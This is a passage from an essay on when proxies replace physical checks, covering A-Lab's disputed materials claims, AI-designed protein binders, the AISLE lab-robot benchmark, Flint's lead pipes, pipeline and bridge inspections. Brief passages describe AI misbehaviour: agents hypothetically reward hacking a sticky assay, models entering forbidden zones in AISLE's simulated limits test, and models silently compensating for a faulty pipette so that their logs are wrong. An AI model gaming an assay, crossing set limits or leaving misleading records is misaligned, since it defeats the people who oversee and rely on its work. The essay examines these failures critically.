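The assay is a physical check if the intended outcome is a protein that binds to the toxin. If the intended outcome is a working antivenom, binding is only a proxy, because a protein can bind to a site on the toxin without making it any less poisonous. A developer who hasn't stated the outcome beforehand will be tempted to stop at whichever check went well.

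Prices are hard to find. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes design sessions of 24 to 48 hours followed by weeks of laboratory work. Horsman (2026) guessed in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that the laboratory tests cost $100,000 or more. If that covers all 1,320 designs, the tests cost at least $76 per design. A control usually adds only a few samples to a batch. Repeating a test in another laboratory costs about as much as the original, plus shipping and the other team's time. Testing whether a medicine works can take years.

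Having a working robot doesn't ensure that any of these checks are done. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) treats proposing an experiment, carrying it out and validating the result as three separate jobs. The ChemAgents system physically carried out seven chemical tasks, the last in a new laboratory. The paper counts this as evidence that the system can execute prescribed tasks, but not as independent confirmation of what it made.

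### A-Lab and its 41 compounds

A-Lab, an automated laboratory built by a group at Berkeley, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic compounds that computers have predicted. In November 2023 the group reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. Two more succeeded after people intervened.

The evidence came from X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal form a repeating pattern, and X-rays scattered from it reinforce each other only at certain angles. An instrument that measures a powder across a range of angles therefore records a series of peaks. The spacing of the atoms determines where the peaks fall, and the kinds of atoms affect how tall they are. To identify the powder, chemists use a method called Rietveld refinement, in which software calculates the peaks that a proposed structure would produce, then adjusts details such as the spacing until they match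 the measured peaks as closely as possible.

At A-Lab, an algorithm analyzed each pattern to determine whether the synthesis had worked. A synthesis counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the powder by weight. If it failed, the system changed the recipe and tried again. The same automated analysis guided the experiments and produced the headline result, so a mistake in it could affect both.

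Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 compounds and concluded that none was new. A-Lab itself had classed 36 of the 43 as full successes and the other seven as partial ones. Among the 36, Leeman and colleagues counted four kinds of error, with some compounds showing several:

- In 18 cases the calculated pattern fitted so badly that it proved nothing, often because it missed strong peaks.
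- In 8 cases the structure that A-Lab fitted to the data was different from the one it had set out to make.
- In 24 cases nothing showed that the atoms had the arrangement that would distinguish the target from a known compound.
- In 3 cases other chemists had already reported the compound.

The missing evidence was about whether atoms in a crystal, such as magnesium and nickel, alternate in a fixed order or share the same positions at random. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, so a target could count as new even if chemists had long known its disordered version. Five of the compounds were closely related to Naples Yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used.

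Leeman and colleagues also found simpler explanations for some powders. For a compound of barium, zirconium, tin and oxygen, they matched the pattern much better with two leftover starting materials and two known compounds. A-Lab's software had measured how well its target fitted the pattern, but a good fit can't rule out a known compound that nobody has compared with the pattern. Leeman and colleagues accepted three of the 43 compounds as correctly made, and other chemists had already reported all three between 2021 and 2023.

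The Berkeley group replied that the compounds were new to A-Lab, and that the system offers a quick way to show that a substance can be made before human chemists take over. In the group's later *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledge that readers could misinterpret the original claims of novelty, which meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After re-analysing the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and found the other four inconclusive. Outside reviewers assessed this re-analysis. Leeman and colleagues had also counted errors in 36 compounds, but theirs was a different set that included two made with human help.

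So one side thinks the automated reading was right at least nine times out of ten, and the other thinks it was wrong about nine times out of ten. Both sides worked from the same measurements. The Berkeley group had the better data, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the patterns from published graphs and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. But more careful reading can't settle a dispute about order when the ordered and disordered versions give nearly the same pattern. That takes a different check, and some of the candidates are surprisingly cheap:

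| Question in dispute | Check that could settle it | Work required |
|---|---|---|
| Is the powder the target or a mixture of known compounds? | Fit the pattern with known compounds and starting materials too | Analysis of existing data |
| Are magnesium and copper ordered in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄? | Look for a peak at 9.3 degrees | A new scan, because A-Lab's began at 10 degrees |
| Did calcium enter the crystal in CaNi(PO₃)₄? | Measure the composition of a pure sample | A second instrument and probably a cleaner synthesis |
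| Are two metals ordered if they scatter X-rays almost equally? | Neutron diffraction | Time at a neutron source |
| Is the compound new to science? | Search the literature, including for disordered versions | A chemist's reading time |

Purity matters to the calcium question because the ingredients contained calcium, so an instrument that averages over the whole powder would detect some even if none had entered the crystal. A-Lab's standard of more than half the powder by weight may be adequate for deciding which recipe to try next, but it is a weak basis for announcing a discovery.

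The dispute over novelty was the easier one to avoid, since a definition of "new" and an up-to-date search would have settled much of it before publication. The correction came 26 months after the original paper, which reported a 17-day campaign. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) now cites A-Lab as evidence that robots, databases and machine learning can work together, without treating its results as a count of new materials. That seems right, because the correction is decent evidence that A-Lab usually made something close to its target materials, but the claim that it discovered 41 materials no longer stands.

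The re-analysis also covered only the reported successes. A-Lab recorded 17 other targets as failures, but the algorithm could have missed some that had in fact been made. A chemist could estimate how often this happened by re-reading a few of the diffraction patterns from those targets, without making any new powder.

### Protein designs that bind

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic had two of its models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, design small proteins to bind to 15 target proteins. The models ran specialist design programs that protein engineers already use, and people provided no scientific guidance after the first prompt. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the designs. Of 1,320 designs, 354 (27 percent) bound to their targets, and 14 of the 15 targets had at least one design that bound.

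This is stronger evidence than A-Lab's first report, because the system that produced the designs didn't decide which ones had worked. But the testing companies have some stake in the results. Adaptyv Bio describes automated laboratories like its own as one of three layers that AI-driven biology needs, so good results also help promote the company.

When the models designed for all the targets in one 48-hour session, 22.6 percent of Opus 4.8's designs and 26.7 percent of Mythos Preview's bound to their targets. With a separate 24-hour session for each target, Mythos Preview reached 35.1 percent. Anthropic compares these figures with 10 to 15 percent in typical campaigns, based on an online collection of results. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic mostly picked well-studied targets that researchers use as benchmarks. For one of them, the protein RBX1, 40 percent of Mythos Preview's designs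 bound, compared with 3.7 percent among entrants to an earlier competition.

Averages hide large differences here too. None of the 90 designs for maltose-binding protein was a confirmed binder, so by the zero-failure rule, the true success rate on that target is probably below about 3.3 percent. Opus 4.8 found binders for TNFα, a protein involved in inflammation, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview found none, and Anthropic doesn't know why.

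Anthropic left a sixteenth target out of the results because the target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately, which made the data inconclusive. That was reasonable, but the full record is 14 successes, one failure and one target without a usable check. A less careful laboratory could have counted the stickiness as binding. A control with an unrelated protein is meant to catch that mistake.

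Anthropic measured whether the proteins bind and how strongly, but not whether they do anything useful. A protein that binds TNFα might not block it, and one that blocks it in a dish might not work as a medicine. Anthropic calls a strong binder only the first step towards a drug-like molecule and plans further tests to confirm the hit rates and binding strengths.

A second campaign shows how much depends on the computed score. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how an internal research model worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, which Anthropic wrote with the investment research firm Citrini. Outside laboratories tested 211 designs. *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that the model had generated 318,000 designs in 64 hours and that 17 of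 those tested met the binding standard Anthropic had set in advance.

That is 8 percent of the tested designs. The targets were different from those in the August study, and the standard may have been too, so this doesn't mean that the newer model was worse than the ones in that study. The design run took a few days at most and ended on the morning of 12 August, according to *Citrini Therapeutics* (Citrini, 2026). The results appeared on 20 October, so making and testing the designs and writing up the results took up to ten weeks.

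The laboratories tested only about one design in 1,500, selected partly by computed score. The 17 successes therefore can't be used to estimate how many of the rejected designs would have worked. If the laboratories had also tested 59 rejected designs, picked at random, and found no binders, they could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 5 percent of the rejects bind. But 5 percent of 318,000 is still almost 16,000 proteins. At $76 each, the 59 tests would cost about $4,500, which is probably worth paying to improve the score but not if the only goal is to find one antivenom.

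Google is working to shorten the loop between design and testing. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, describes AI agents that design molecules, test them using laboratory robots and use the results in the next round. The agents found molecules that bind to cancer targets with single-digit nanomolar affinity, so a few billionths of a mole per litre can occupy half of the target. Anthropic uses a similar threshold for a strong binder.

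Controls matter more when AI agents use test results to design the next round of molecules than in a single round of tests. If an assay gives high readings to molecules that stick to everything, running it once would produce a few false passes. Agents that learn from the readings would design stickier molecules each round, and the reported improvement would be reward hacking. Each batch could include a molecule that should have no effect. If its readings rose along with the others, that would reveal the problem.

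### Language models in charge of the equipment

Anthropic's models produced designs for people to test in laboratories. The benchmark AISLE (AI Scientists' Last Exam) tests whether models can also run the experiments. Its organisers connected seven models to two automated laboratories, one in Sydney and one in Singapore. The models proposed recipes, robots carried them out and instruments returned the measurements. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the creation of A-Lab, is a participant.

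The organisers chose cheap and quick chemistry, such as mixing coloured solutions to match a target colour, so that they could run 4,079 real experiments. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), the fullest press account, reports that models usually had 12 rounds to reach a target. In Sydney, 3 of the 54 runs with four ingredients met the strict standard. None of the 54 runs with eight ingredients did, though the true success rate could still be as high as about 5 percent.

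OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored highest overall among the models that completed all the physical tests, with 41 out of 100. On finding recipes, it scored 91 in simulation and 16 on the real equipment, so a developer who relied on the simulated score would have had little warning of how badly it could do with real liquids.

Some of the difficulty came from faulty equipment. In 20 runs, the organisers made the pipetting inaccurate partway through without telling the model. DeepTech深科技 reports that the models got back to the target in 12 of these runs. Gemini, which had the best score for finding recipes, recovered in none of its three runs. Three runs is a very small sample, and a model with a 60 percent chance of recovering in each run would fail all three about 6 percent of the time.

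The records of individual runs are more informative. Claude retested an old recipe, got a clearly different result and concluded that the system had changed. But it kept mixing data from before and after the change, and recovered only in the last round. Kimi, a Chinese model, also noticed the inconsistency, but attributed it to noise and never recovered.

机器之心 adds that models tried to compensate for the error without showing much ability to recognise a faulty device and ask for calibration. A manager who looks only at the final colour may not mind, even though the written recipe can be wrong as a result. Suppose a pipette delivers 10 percent less than it should. If the experiment needs 100 microlitres, the model learns to request 111, and the colour comes out right but the log records 111. Another laboratory that follows the log with an accurate pipette will then add 11 percent too much.

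Repeating the experiment elsewhere would expose a miscalibrated pipette, but checking the pipette directly costs much less. The robot can dispense water onto a balance, where 100 microlitres should weigh a tenth of a gram. A laboratory can schedule this test every morning rather than rely on the AI to request it.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a more general rule that every automated action should return evidence that it happened, not just a report that the software sent the command. For a pipette, the evidence could be a change in weight or a picture of the filled well. *AEGIS* (2026), which presents a monitoring system for low-cost pipetting robots, reports that failures in laboratories using such robots often go unnoticed until a later assay fails or somebody sees an empty well. By then the laboratory may have spent days working on a missing sample.

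AEGIS checks the robot's instructions before a run and monitors the physical work during it. A cheap model screens everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable but more expensive one. As with the warehouse camera, someone still has to examine a few of the runs that the cheap model doesn't flag.

AISLE also tested whether models stay within limits. The organisers marked some colours as forbidden zones and told the models in advance. A model passed only if it reached the target without ever entering a zone, and every model's pass rate was zero. In one run, the Chinese model GLM wrongly predicted that its next recipe would avoid the zone. It made the same mistake in the next round, which ended the run.

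This test was run in simulation, where forbidden colours are harmless, so it doesn't measure how often AI systems would cause accidents. But it shows the danger of judging such work only by its result. A model can end on the right colour after crossing a forbidden zone, and if that zone represented a mixture that catches fire, a check at the end would come too late. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* therefore calls for physical interlocks and emergency stops that the AI planner cannot override.

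Rehearsing a procedure in simulation can prevent some of these mistakes. According to 机器之心, Google's VERID system keeps a digital copy of the laboratory that tracks the robot arm, the liquids and the supplies, so an agent can try out a procedure before the robot performs it. Such a copy could show that a bottle is nearly empty or that the arm would hit something, but not what an untested reaction will produce, unless someone has already built that knowledge in.

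*TwinLab-Bench* (2026) measured how well a language model can stand in for a laboratory. The model answered requests that real laboratories had once made. Its answers deviated from the recorded ones on 41 percent of requests when it worked from a task description, and on 14 percent when it worked from the raw source material. Even at the 14 percent rate, an AI system that ran 12 rounds against such a stand-in would have only a 16 percent chance of getting a faithful answer every time, if deviations were independent.

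### Are laboratory checks becoming cheap?

The best evidence that they are comes from the chemistry part of Anthropic's August study. After making a molecule, a chemist has to confirm its identity and purity. Nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) produces a spectrum whose peaks show how many hydrogen atoms the molecule has and what they are attached to. Liquid chromatography with mass spectrometry (LC-MS) separates the sample into its components and measures the mass of their molecules. The NMR measurement takes two or three minutes and the LC-MS run about ten, but a chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour to interpret the output.

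Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5 the raw files for one routine sample from a contract laboratory. It worked on the two analyses at the same time and returned the NMR results in 23 minutes and the LC-MS results in 19. It put the purity at 96.4 percent, compared with the laboratory's 96.33, and its hydrogen counts were within 0.08 of the laboratory's for every peak.

Most of the time saved was waiting time. According to the laboratory's records, hands-on processing took only about two minutes per NMR spectrum, so Claude was slower at that step. But the finished report took four days, because the laboratory's chemists handle one molecule at a time and other work comes up in between. In a project with 12 rounds, where each round needs the previous round's report, four-day reports add up to 48 days. If measurement and reading took about 35 minutes per round, the same 12 rounds would take seven hours,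 plus the time to make the samples.

The test also shows where an AI reading still needs a check. Claude suspected that four broad peaks came from hydrogen attached to nitrogen or oxygen, and proposed adding heavy water, which makes such peaks shrink or vanish. The laboratory had already done this. Given the results, Claude first reported that all four peaks had disappeared, then checked its work and found that only two had. Its final answer agreed with the laboratory's, but a hurried user might have accepted the first one. The test covered only one sample, and by the zero-failure rule, one correct result shows with 95 percent confidence only that the error rate is below 95 percent.

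Messier data are harder to analyze. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks based on raw experimental data. DeepTech深科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 67 percent of the available points, up from 44 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, GPT-6 Astra's count of the bacterial colonies on a plate was about 12 percent too high. It had missed some colonies and marked empty spots as colonies, and because these errors partly cancelled out, the total understated how many mistakes it had made.

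Automation is also making some experiments cheap. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* describes a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that builds robot-run laboratories. According to DeepTech深科技, GPT-5 designed recipes for making proteins outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots tested more than 36,000 of them in six rounds. The best recipe cut the cost of a given amount of protein by about 40 percent. The rounds averaged about 6,000 physical checks each, more than the 5,040 attempts in the entire robot training run described earlier. For chemistry that fits in tiny wells and gives a quick reading, physical checks may already be plentiful enough to train on.

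So the pessimistic view of physical checks is too broad. The cost of interpreting results is falling fast, as is the cost of running small, standard tests. But the gains are largest in the early checks. Reading an X-ray pattern faster doesn't purify the powder, and 36,000 tests in tiny wells don't show how a protein behaves in a patient. As first assays become cheaper, laboratories will have more promising results that need to be repeated elsewhere or tested for function, which may lengthen the backlog that scientists already report.

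Cheap automated analysis also makes it more important to know how often the software is wrong. Laboratories can measure this inexpensively by mixing samples with known contents in with the unknown ones, without labeling them for the software. A-Lab could have included known disordered compounds and simple mixtures of starting materials, then counted how many the algorithm accepted as new ordered compounds. If it had wrongly accepted none of 59 such powders, that would have supported a false-pass rate below 5 percent for similar samples. Most of the powders would have needed X-ray measurement but no new synthesis.

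## Infrastructure that is buried, remote or in constant use

A water utility that wants to know what a buried pipe is made of usually has to dig, and it may first need a crew, a street permit and the owner's consent. A laboratory, by comparison, can add a few known samples to a batch for little more than the price of measuring them. Power lines and remote pipelines are expensive to check for different reasons. Workers have to switch off a power line, or use special methods for live wires, before they can touch a suspect insulator. A desert pipeline may be a day's drive from the nearest person who can examine it. Some failures also appear very late. If a crew scratches a pipe's protective coating, the steel may corrode for a decade before it leaks, so a model trained on past leaks learns mostly about work done long ago.

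Flint, Michigan, is an unusually informative case, because crews eventually dug at nearly every address where a model had predicted what they would find.

### Predicting what lies under a front yard

In 2014 Flint switched its water supply to the Flint River without treating the water properly. The water corroded the city's pipes and picked up lead, largely from the service lines that connect homes to the water main. To remove those lines, the city had to know where they were. It had over 100,000 handwritten index cards and a set of annotated maps, many of them incomplete or wrong. Crews found copper along the whole line at only 1,115 of the 1,489 homes recorded as having copper lines.

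Abernethy, Chojnacki and colleagues (2018), in *ActiveRemediation*, describe the model they built to fill the gaps. It gave each home a probability that its line contained lead or galvanised steel, which the city also replaced and which most counts of Flint's "lead" lines include. The prediction took two steps:

1. A large set of decision trees estimated the risk from the home's age, value and location, the old records, water tests and over 3,000 basement inspections.
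2. A second model adjusted the estimates by voting precinct. Where crews had dug little, it kept the precinct close to the city average.

The model separated hazardous lines from safe ones well, with an AUROC of 0.94 on homes held back from training. But the researchers chose those homes at random, so many had neighbours in the training data, and neighbouring houses often have the same kind of pipe. In later work, the team kept whole neighbourhoods out of training, which is a fairer test of a model meant for streets where nobody has dug.

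The model's probability stood in for the physical check, excavating the pipe. If a lead pipe wrongly passed, a family would go on drinking from it while the city believed it was copper.

### Digging to remove lead and digging to learn

An excavation that ended in a replacement cost about $5,000, and one that found only copper cost about $2,500. A hydrovac truck, which loosens soil with a jet of water and sucks it up, could instead dig a small inspection hole beside the valve where the public and private parts of the line meet. This cost as little as $250, but the truck couldn't get through pavement, and 20 to 25 percent of attempts failed.

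Digging a hydrovac hole to check the line first saves $2,500 if the line is copper and wastes $250 if it is lead, so it is worth doing when the chance of copper is above 10 percent, or about 13 percent once failed holes are included. Skipping the hole therefore saves money only at homes where the model's predicted chance of lead is very high. Abernethy and colleagues calculated that, for 1,000 homes of which 770 need a new line, checking every home first costs an average of $5,325 per line replaced, compared with $5,747 without checking.

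The small holes also gave the model better data. The programme had begun with homes where lead seemed likely and where children, pregnant women or elderly people lived. In the first large group, 165 of 171 excavations uncovered lead in the public part of the line. A model trained on those digs alone would have predicted lead almost everywhere. The researchers therefore asked for hydrovac inspections across the city, and early on they could largely choose the sites.

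Their method sends replacement crews to the homes with the highest predicted risk. It sends inspection crews to homes chosen partly by chance, with a preference for those where the result would be most informative, which in Flint meant a predicted risk near 70 percent. After each round of digging, the researchers retrain the model with the results and draw up new lists.

A learning dig that finds copper is still useful, but it lowers the *hit rate*, the share of digs that find lead. By September 2017 crews had identified the lines at 6,506 homes and replaced 4,419, or 68 percent, while the hit rate for replacement visits alone was 81 percent. A manager judged on the combined figure would have a reason to cut the learning digs first, and the model would then get worse for a while before anyone noticed.

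In a simulation on homes where crews had already dug, the full method had a hit rate of 98 percent and cut the cost per replacement from $5,818 to $5,196. Abernethy and colleagues estimated savings of about $11 million over 18,000 replacements. The simulation ignored the time crews spend moving between scattered homes, and the real programme never followed the method completely. Officials used it to manage the hydrovac work, but it had less influence on which homes got new pipes because those choices were more political. The 2017 results therefore can't be attributed entirely to the model.

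### What happened when the city stopped following the model

*How a Feel-Good AI Story Went Wrong in Flint* (2019), Route Fifty's reprint of Alexis Madrigal's article for The Atlantic, reports that through 2017 workers had inspected 8,833 homes and replaced the pipes at 6,228 of them, or 70 percent. The city then gave the engineering firm AECOM a $5 million contract to speed up the work. AECOM stopped using the model's predictions, and by mid-December 2018 it had checked another 10,531 properties and found lead at 1,567, or 15 percent.

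Some of the reasons were administrative. The old team left before the new one started. AECOM's project manager said the firm had only a "heat map" of the city, but Eric Schwartz, one of the model's creators, said his team had offered a score for every address. Other reasons were political. The mayor wanted work in every ward and at every house on a chosen block, because residents had complained that crews did a neighbour's house and skipped theirs. The mayor also switched from small hydrovac holes to full excavation after the holes missed some lead in lines that looked like copper.

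The drop from 70 to 15 percent exaggerates the effect of abandoning the model, because crews in 2017 had already dug up many of the most obvious lead pipes. The final counts allow an estimate of how much. Michigan Public's *End of the Line* (2026) reports that the city inspected its last line at the end of July 2026. In all, crews excavated about 31,930 addresses, replaced 11,600 lead lines, cut and capped another 1,380, and found copper at 18,950.

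If these counts and the earlier ones cover the same kinds of home, about 23,100 of the addresses were still unchecked at the start of 2018, and about 6,750 of those had lead. Crews choosing among them at random would have found lead about 29 percent of the time, or 25 percent excluding the capped lines. Much of the fall would therefore have happened anyway, but the 2018 programme still did worse than random selection. An analysis submitted to the court at the time reached the same conclusion, according to Water Online (2019).

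This was possible because of where the crews dug. From January to August 2018, they found lead in 156 of the 163 homes they dug up in the Fifth Ward, where the model predicted the most lead. In the Second Ward, they found it in 46 of the 1,220 homes they dug up. *Getting the Lead Out* (Webb, Abernethy and Schwartz, 2020) reports that the five precincts with the highest predicted hit rates had 74 excavations between them in 2018, while the five most excavated precincts had 1,565.

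The model correctly predicted that those five most excavated precincts were poor places to dig, but its predictions for them add up to about 302 lead lines, more than twice the roughly 133 that crews found. Webb and colleagues don't discuss this error. Predictions that are good enough to decide where to dig next may be too inaccurate for estimating how many lead pipes remain.

The city-wide estimates had the same problem at first. In late 2016 the researchers estimated that 20,600 to 37,100 lines needed replacing, but crews eventually replaced or capped 12,980 lead lines. Empty homes that nobody excavated may explain part of the gap. By the end of 2018, Schwartz had data from thousands more digs and estimated that 4,964 to 6,119 homes still had hazardous lines. Crews later found about 5,185, or 3,805 excluding capped lines.

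Webb and colleagues also give a formula for the cost of a low hit rate. By then contractors earned $3,000 for an excavation that found copper, so with a hit rate of r the average cost is:

cost per lead line replaced = $5,000 + (1/r − 1) × $3,000

This comes to about $6,290 at 70 percent and $22,000 at 15 percent. The $22,000 figure is too high for 2018 as a whole because some of that year's digs were cheap hydrovac holes.

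In 2019 the city agreed in a legal settlement to return to the model. The environmental group NRDC, which had sued the city, describes in its *Flint Safe Water Case Update* a priority list of up to 5,200 addresses that crews had to finish before digging almost anywhere else. Webb and colleagues, who were assessing their own model, report that the hit rate nearly recovered. The work still ran late, and in 2024 a federal court found the city in contempt for missing deadlines. The state then took over the remaining work that the settlement required, according to NRDC's *Concerned Pastors for Social Action v. Khouri*, which also describes the contempt ruling.

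Flint eventually dug nearly everywhere, so the model could change the order of the digs but not prevent most of those that found copper. At $3,000 each, those digs would have cost almost $57 million. The model's predicted savings depended on leaving some pipes unchecked, and AECOM's project manager thought residents would never trust a computer model enough to accept that. Ignoring the model mainly delayed replacements, so thousands of families kept their lead pipes while crews confirmed that other families had copper.

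### Checking the pipes recorded as lead-free

Most cities will not dig up every yard to check for lead pipes. A 2024 federal rule, the Lead and Copper Rule Improvements, requires most US water systems to replace their lead service lines within about ten years and to test a random sample of the lines they have recorded as non-lead. EPA (2024) explains the procedure.

The water system first pools its non-lead lines, leaving out those that records show were installed after a lead ban took effect (June 1988 at the latest), those already inspected at two points, and those that replaced lead or hazardous galvanised lines. It then draws lines from the pool at random. The number depends on the size of the pool, from 20 percent of a pool under 1,500 to 384 lines for a pool over 50,000.

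To check a pipe, workers have to look at the outside of it in at least two places. They can dig, open the meter pit or look where the pipe enters the building. If the utility and the homeowner each own part of the pipe, workers have to see both parts. If the owner refuses access, the utility picks another pipe at random. This keeps the sample at full size but could bias the result if homes with reluctant or absent owners are more likely to have old pipes. Flint instead shut off the water at properties whose owners refused.

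The method used for a batch of packed orders can also be used to calculate how much a clean sample proves. The last column shows how many lead lines the pool must contain for the sample to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one.

| Lines in the pool | Lines to inspect | Lead lines needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 14 |
| 2,150 | 341 | 18 |
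| 10,000 | 371 | 79 |
| 100,000 | 384 | 776 |

The sample would easily expose records as bad as Flint's, where a quarter of the lines that were recorded as copper and checked by crews turned out to be something else. At that error rate, even 20 inspections would almost certainly find a misclassified line. But the sample could find no errors in a large city that still had hundreds of lead pipes recorded as safe, or in a village where a tenth of the pool was misclassified. The procedure also sets no error rate at which an inventory fails. A utility that finds lead must report it, correct the inventory, work out whether the method that misclassified the line has a wider problem, and do whatever else the state requires.

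EPA's *LCRI Service Line Inventories* (2026), guidance published in August, encourages utilities to use AI and other predictive models to classify service lines of unknown material if the state regulator approves. A line that a model classifies as non-lead stays in the validation pool, so the model doesn't replace the physical check. But a city with 100,000 such lines would have to confirm only 0.4 percent of them, and most systems have until the end of 2034 to do so.

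The guidance treats human experience similarly. In its hypothetical example, an operator has examined over 200 lines in 23 years without seeing lead, and colleagues report the same for about 300 more lines. The regulator accepts this as evidence that the whole system is free of lead, but still requires workers to inspect a random 20 percent of the lines. The inspection is sensible because the operator saw only lines that needed repairs or maintenance, which may differ from the rest.

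A "model" can also be very simple. Under the guidance, a utility can inspect a random sample of its unknown lines and, if none contains lead, classify all the others as non-lead. If some do contain lead, the utility may have to model different parts of the town separately. This is reasonable when one builder built a whole subdivision at once, but it risks leaving each part with only a small sample. Suppose a utility inspects 30 lines in each of ten neighbourhoods and finds lead in only one neighbourhood. In each of the other nine, the sample is still compatible with lead in nearly a tenth of the lines. The guidance lets the regulator decide how much confidence to require.

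Some inferences are never physically checked. In another invented example, a utility has records for 70 of 100 homes built after a local ban on lead lines, and classifies the other 30 by analogy. All 100 stay out of the validation pool, so the only safeguard left is the assumption that the builder obeyed the plumbing code.

A utility can ask to skip the later validation if it has already done inspections at least as strict. This avoids digging twice, but the inspections should be ones that the modellers didn't use for training. CDM Smith's *Validating non-lead service lines* gives 1 November 2027 as the deadline for both the inspections and the request.

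Willson reports in *EPA finalizes lead pipe guidance over enviro objections* (2026) that environmental activists think the guidance offers utilities work-arounds that could delay the removal of lead.

The rule is being challenged in court. The American Water Works Association, a trade group for water utilities, objects to the ten-year deadline and to duties concerning the privately owned parts of lines. The Trump administration has defended the rule, which dates from the Biden administration. A federal appeals court in Washington heard arguments on 30 September 2026, and the rule remains in effect while the case continues, according to Kutzing and McProud, who advise water utilities. The association has also published its own guide to validation, as Mitchell Williams' *Validating Non-Lead Service Lines/A Practical Framework* (2026) notes. According to EPIC's *LSL Policy Lowdown* (2026), many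 utilities are waiting for the case to be settled before fully committing to replacement.

Whatever the court decides, utilities have a practical reason to want good predictions, because digging to identify a line costs $3,000, according to the Rockefeller Foundation. The foundation has worked since 2019 with BlueConduit, which offers other cities home-by-home predictions based on the algorithm first used in Flint.

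### Verification digs on oil and gas pipelines

Pipeline operators have long faced a similar problem with corrosion. They send a sensor vehicle through the pipe, often pushed by the oil or gas. A common type magnetises the steel wall and measures the magnetic field that leaks out where metal is missing. Software and analysts use this signal to estimate each defect's depth, so the reading is a proxy. To check the estimate physically, a crew digs down to the pipe, cleans it and measures the defect directly.

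API 1163, an American Petroleum Institute standard, sets out how to compare the two. The vehicle's supplier states its expected accuracy, for example that its depth measurements will be off by no more than 10 percent of the wall thickness for 80 percent of defects. The operator then tests whether a particular run met that specification. For a low-risk line, earlier inspection records may be enough. A stronger conclusion requires verification digs, and measuring the accuracy of a run takes many of them.

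The eight digs below are invented. Depths are percentages of wall thickness, and a positive difference means the vehicle reported a deeper defect than the crew found.

| Why the crew dug | Reported depth | Measured depth | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among the deepest reported | 62 | 55 | +7 |
| Among the deepest reported | 58 | 44 | +14 |
| Among the deepest reported | 55 | 51 | +4 |
| Among the deepest reported | 53 | 47 | +6 |
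| Picked at random | 24 | 29 | −5 |
| Picked at random | 21 | 23 | −2 |
| Picked at random | 18 | 41 | −23 |
| Picked at random | 15 | 12 | +3 |

Six of the eight readings, or 75 percent, are within 10 points. A vehicle that met its specification would get six or fewer within that range about half the time, so the operator has no grounds to reject the run. But a vehicle that was within 10 points only half the time would still get six or more about 14 percent of the time, so eight digs are too few to show whether the vehicle meets its specification.

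The average difference is only +0.5 because the errors in the two groups nearly cancel. The vehicle's readings were too high by an average of about 8 points for the deepest defects and too low by about 7 for the random ones. Some overstatement is expected among the deepest readings, because picking the highest numbers also picks readings that are too high by chance. Operators have good reason to dig up the deepest defects first, since they are the most urgent. But an operator who dug up only those would conclude that the vehicle tends to overstate depth, which is the safer error, and would never find the defect reported at 18 percent that had eaten through 41 percent of the wall.

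Timing and location can also make the comparison unreliable. If the crew digs two years after the run, the corrosion may have deepened, making a correct reading look like an underestimate. The crew also has to be sure that the pit it measures is the one in the record.

### When the inspectors disagree

While the crew in the trench has a gauge, a bridge inspector relies mostly on eyesight and judgement, and rates each main part of the bridge from 0 to 9. In 2001 the US Federal Highway Administration published a study of how consistent these ratings are. In the study, 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies carried out ten inspection tasks at seven test bridges, with the same information, instructions and tools.

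The same part of a bridge could receive up to five different ratings. The researchers predicted that 68 percent of ratings would be within one point of the average and 95 percent within two. *Routine Highway Bridge Inspection Condition Documentation Accuracy and Reliability*, a later paper on the study, gives the same two-point range. Factors that appeared related to the results included the inspector's eyesight and fear of traffic, as well as the light.

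A one-point difference matters because US practice treats a rating of 5 as fair and 4 as poor. If ratings follow a bell curve as wide as the study suggests, about 31 percent of inspectors would give a 4 or lower to a part whose average rating is 5. Four inspectors who worked independently and averaged their ratings would still wrongly rate the part as poor about 16 percent of the time. That figure would be higher if their errors were related, for example because all four inspected the part in the same poor light.

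This affects any AI system that rates bridges from drone photographs. By the same bell curve, a system that always gave the average rating of a large group of inspectors would agree with a single inspector only about 38 percent of the time. A highway agency that treated that inspector's rating as the truth would record the other 62 percent of the system's ratings as errors. An AI system trained to imitate one inspector could score much higher by copying that person's habits, including the bad ones.

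Before using inspectors to judge such a system, an agency could have two of them rate the same bridges independently. If they disagree by a point as often as the AI system disagrees with either of them, the comparison can't show that the system is worse than a person. For the defects that matter most, measuring the damage is better than asking another inspector. An ultrasonic gauge can measure how much steel is left in a rusted beam, and a core drilled from a concrete deck can show whether its layers have separated, though using the gauge may require closing a lane and coring leaves a hole to repair.

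## Finding out whether a proxy has replaced the outcome

A highway agency that can't close a lane for every ultrasonic reading will judge most of its beams from photographs. This is reasonable if the agency labels the results as photographic ratings and reports how far off they were when last checked against the ultrasonic gauge. If it still reports beams as sound after everyone has stopped using the gauge, the practice has become a *silent fallback*, the unannounced replacement of a physical check by a proxy.

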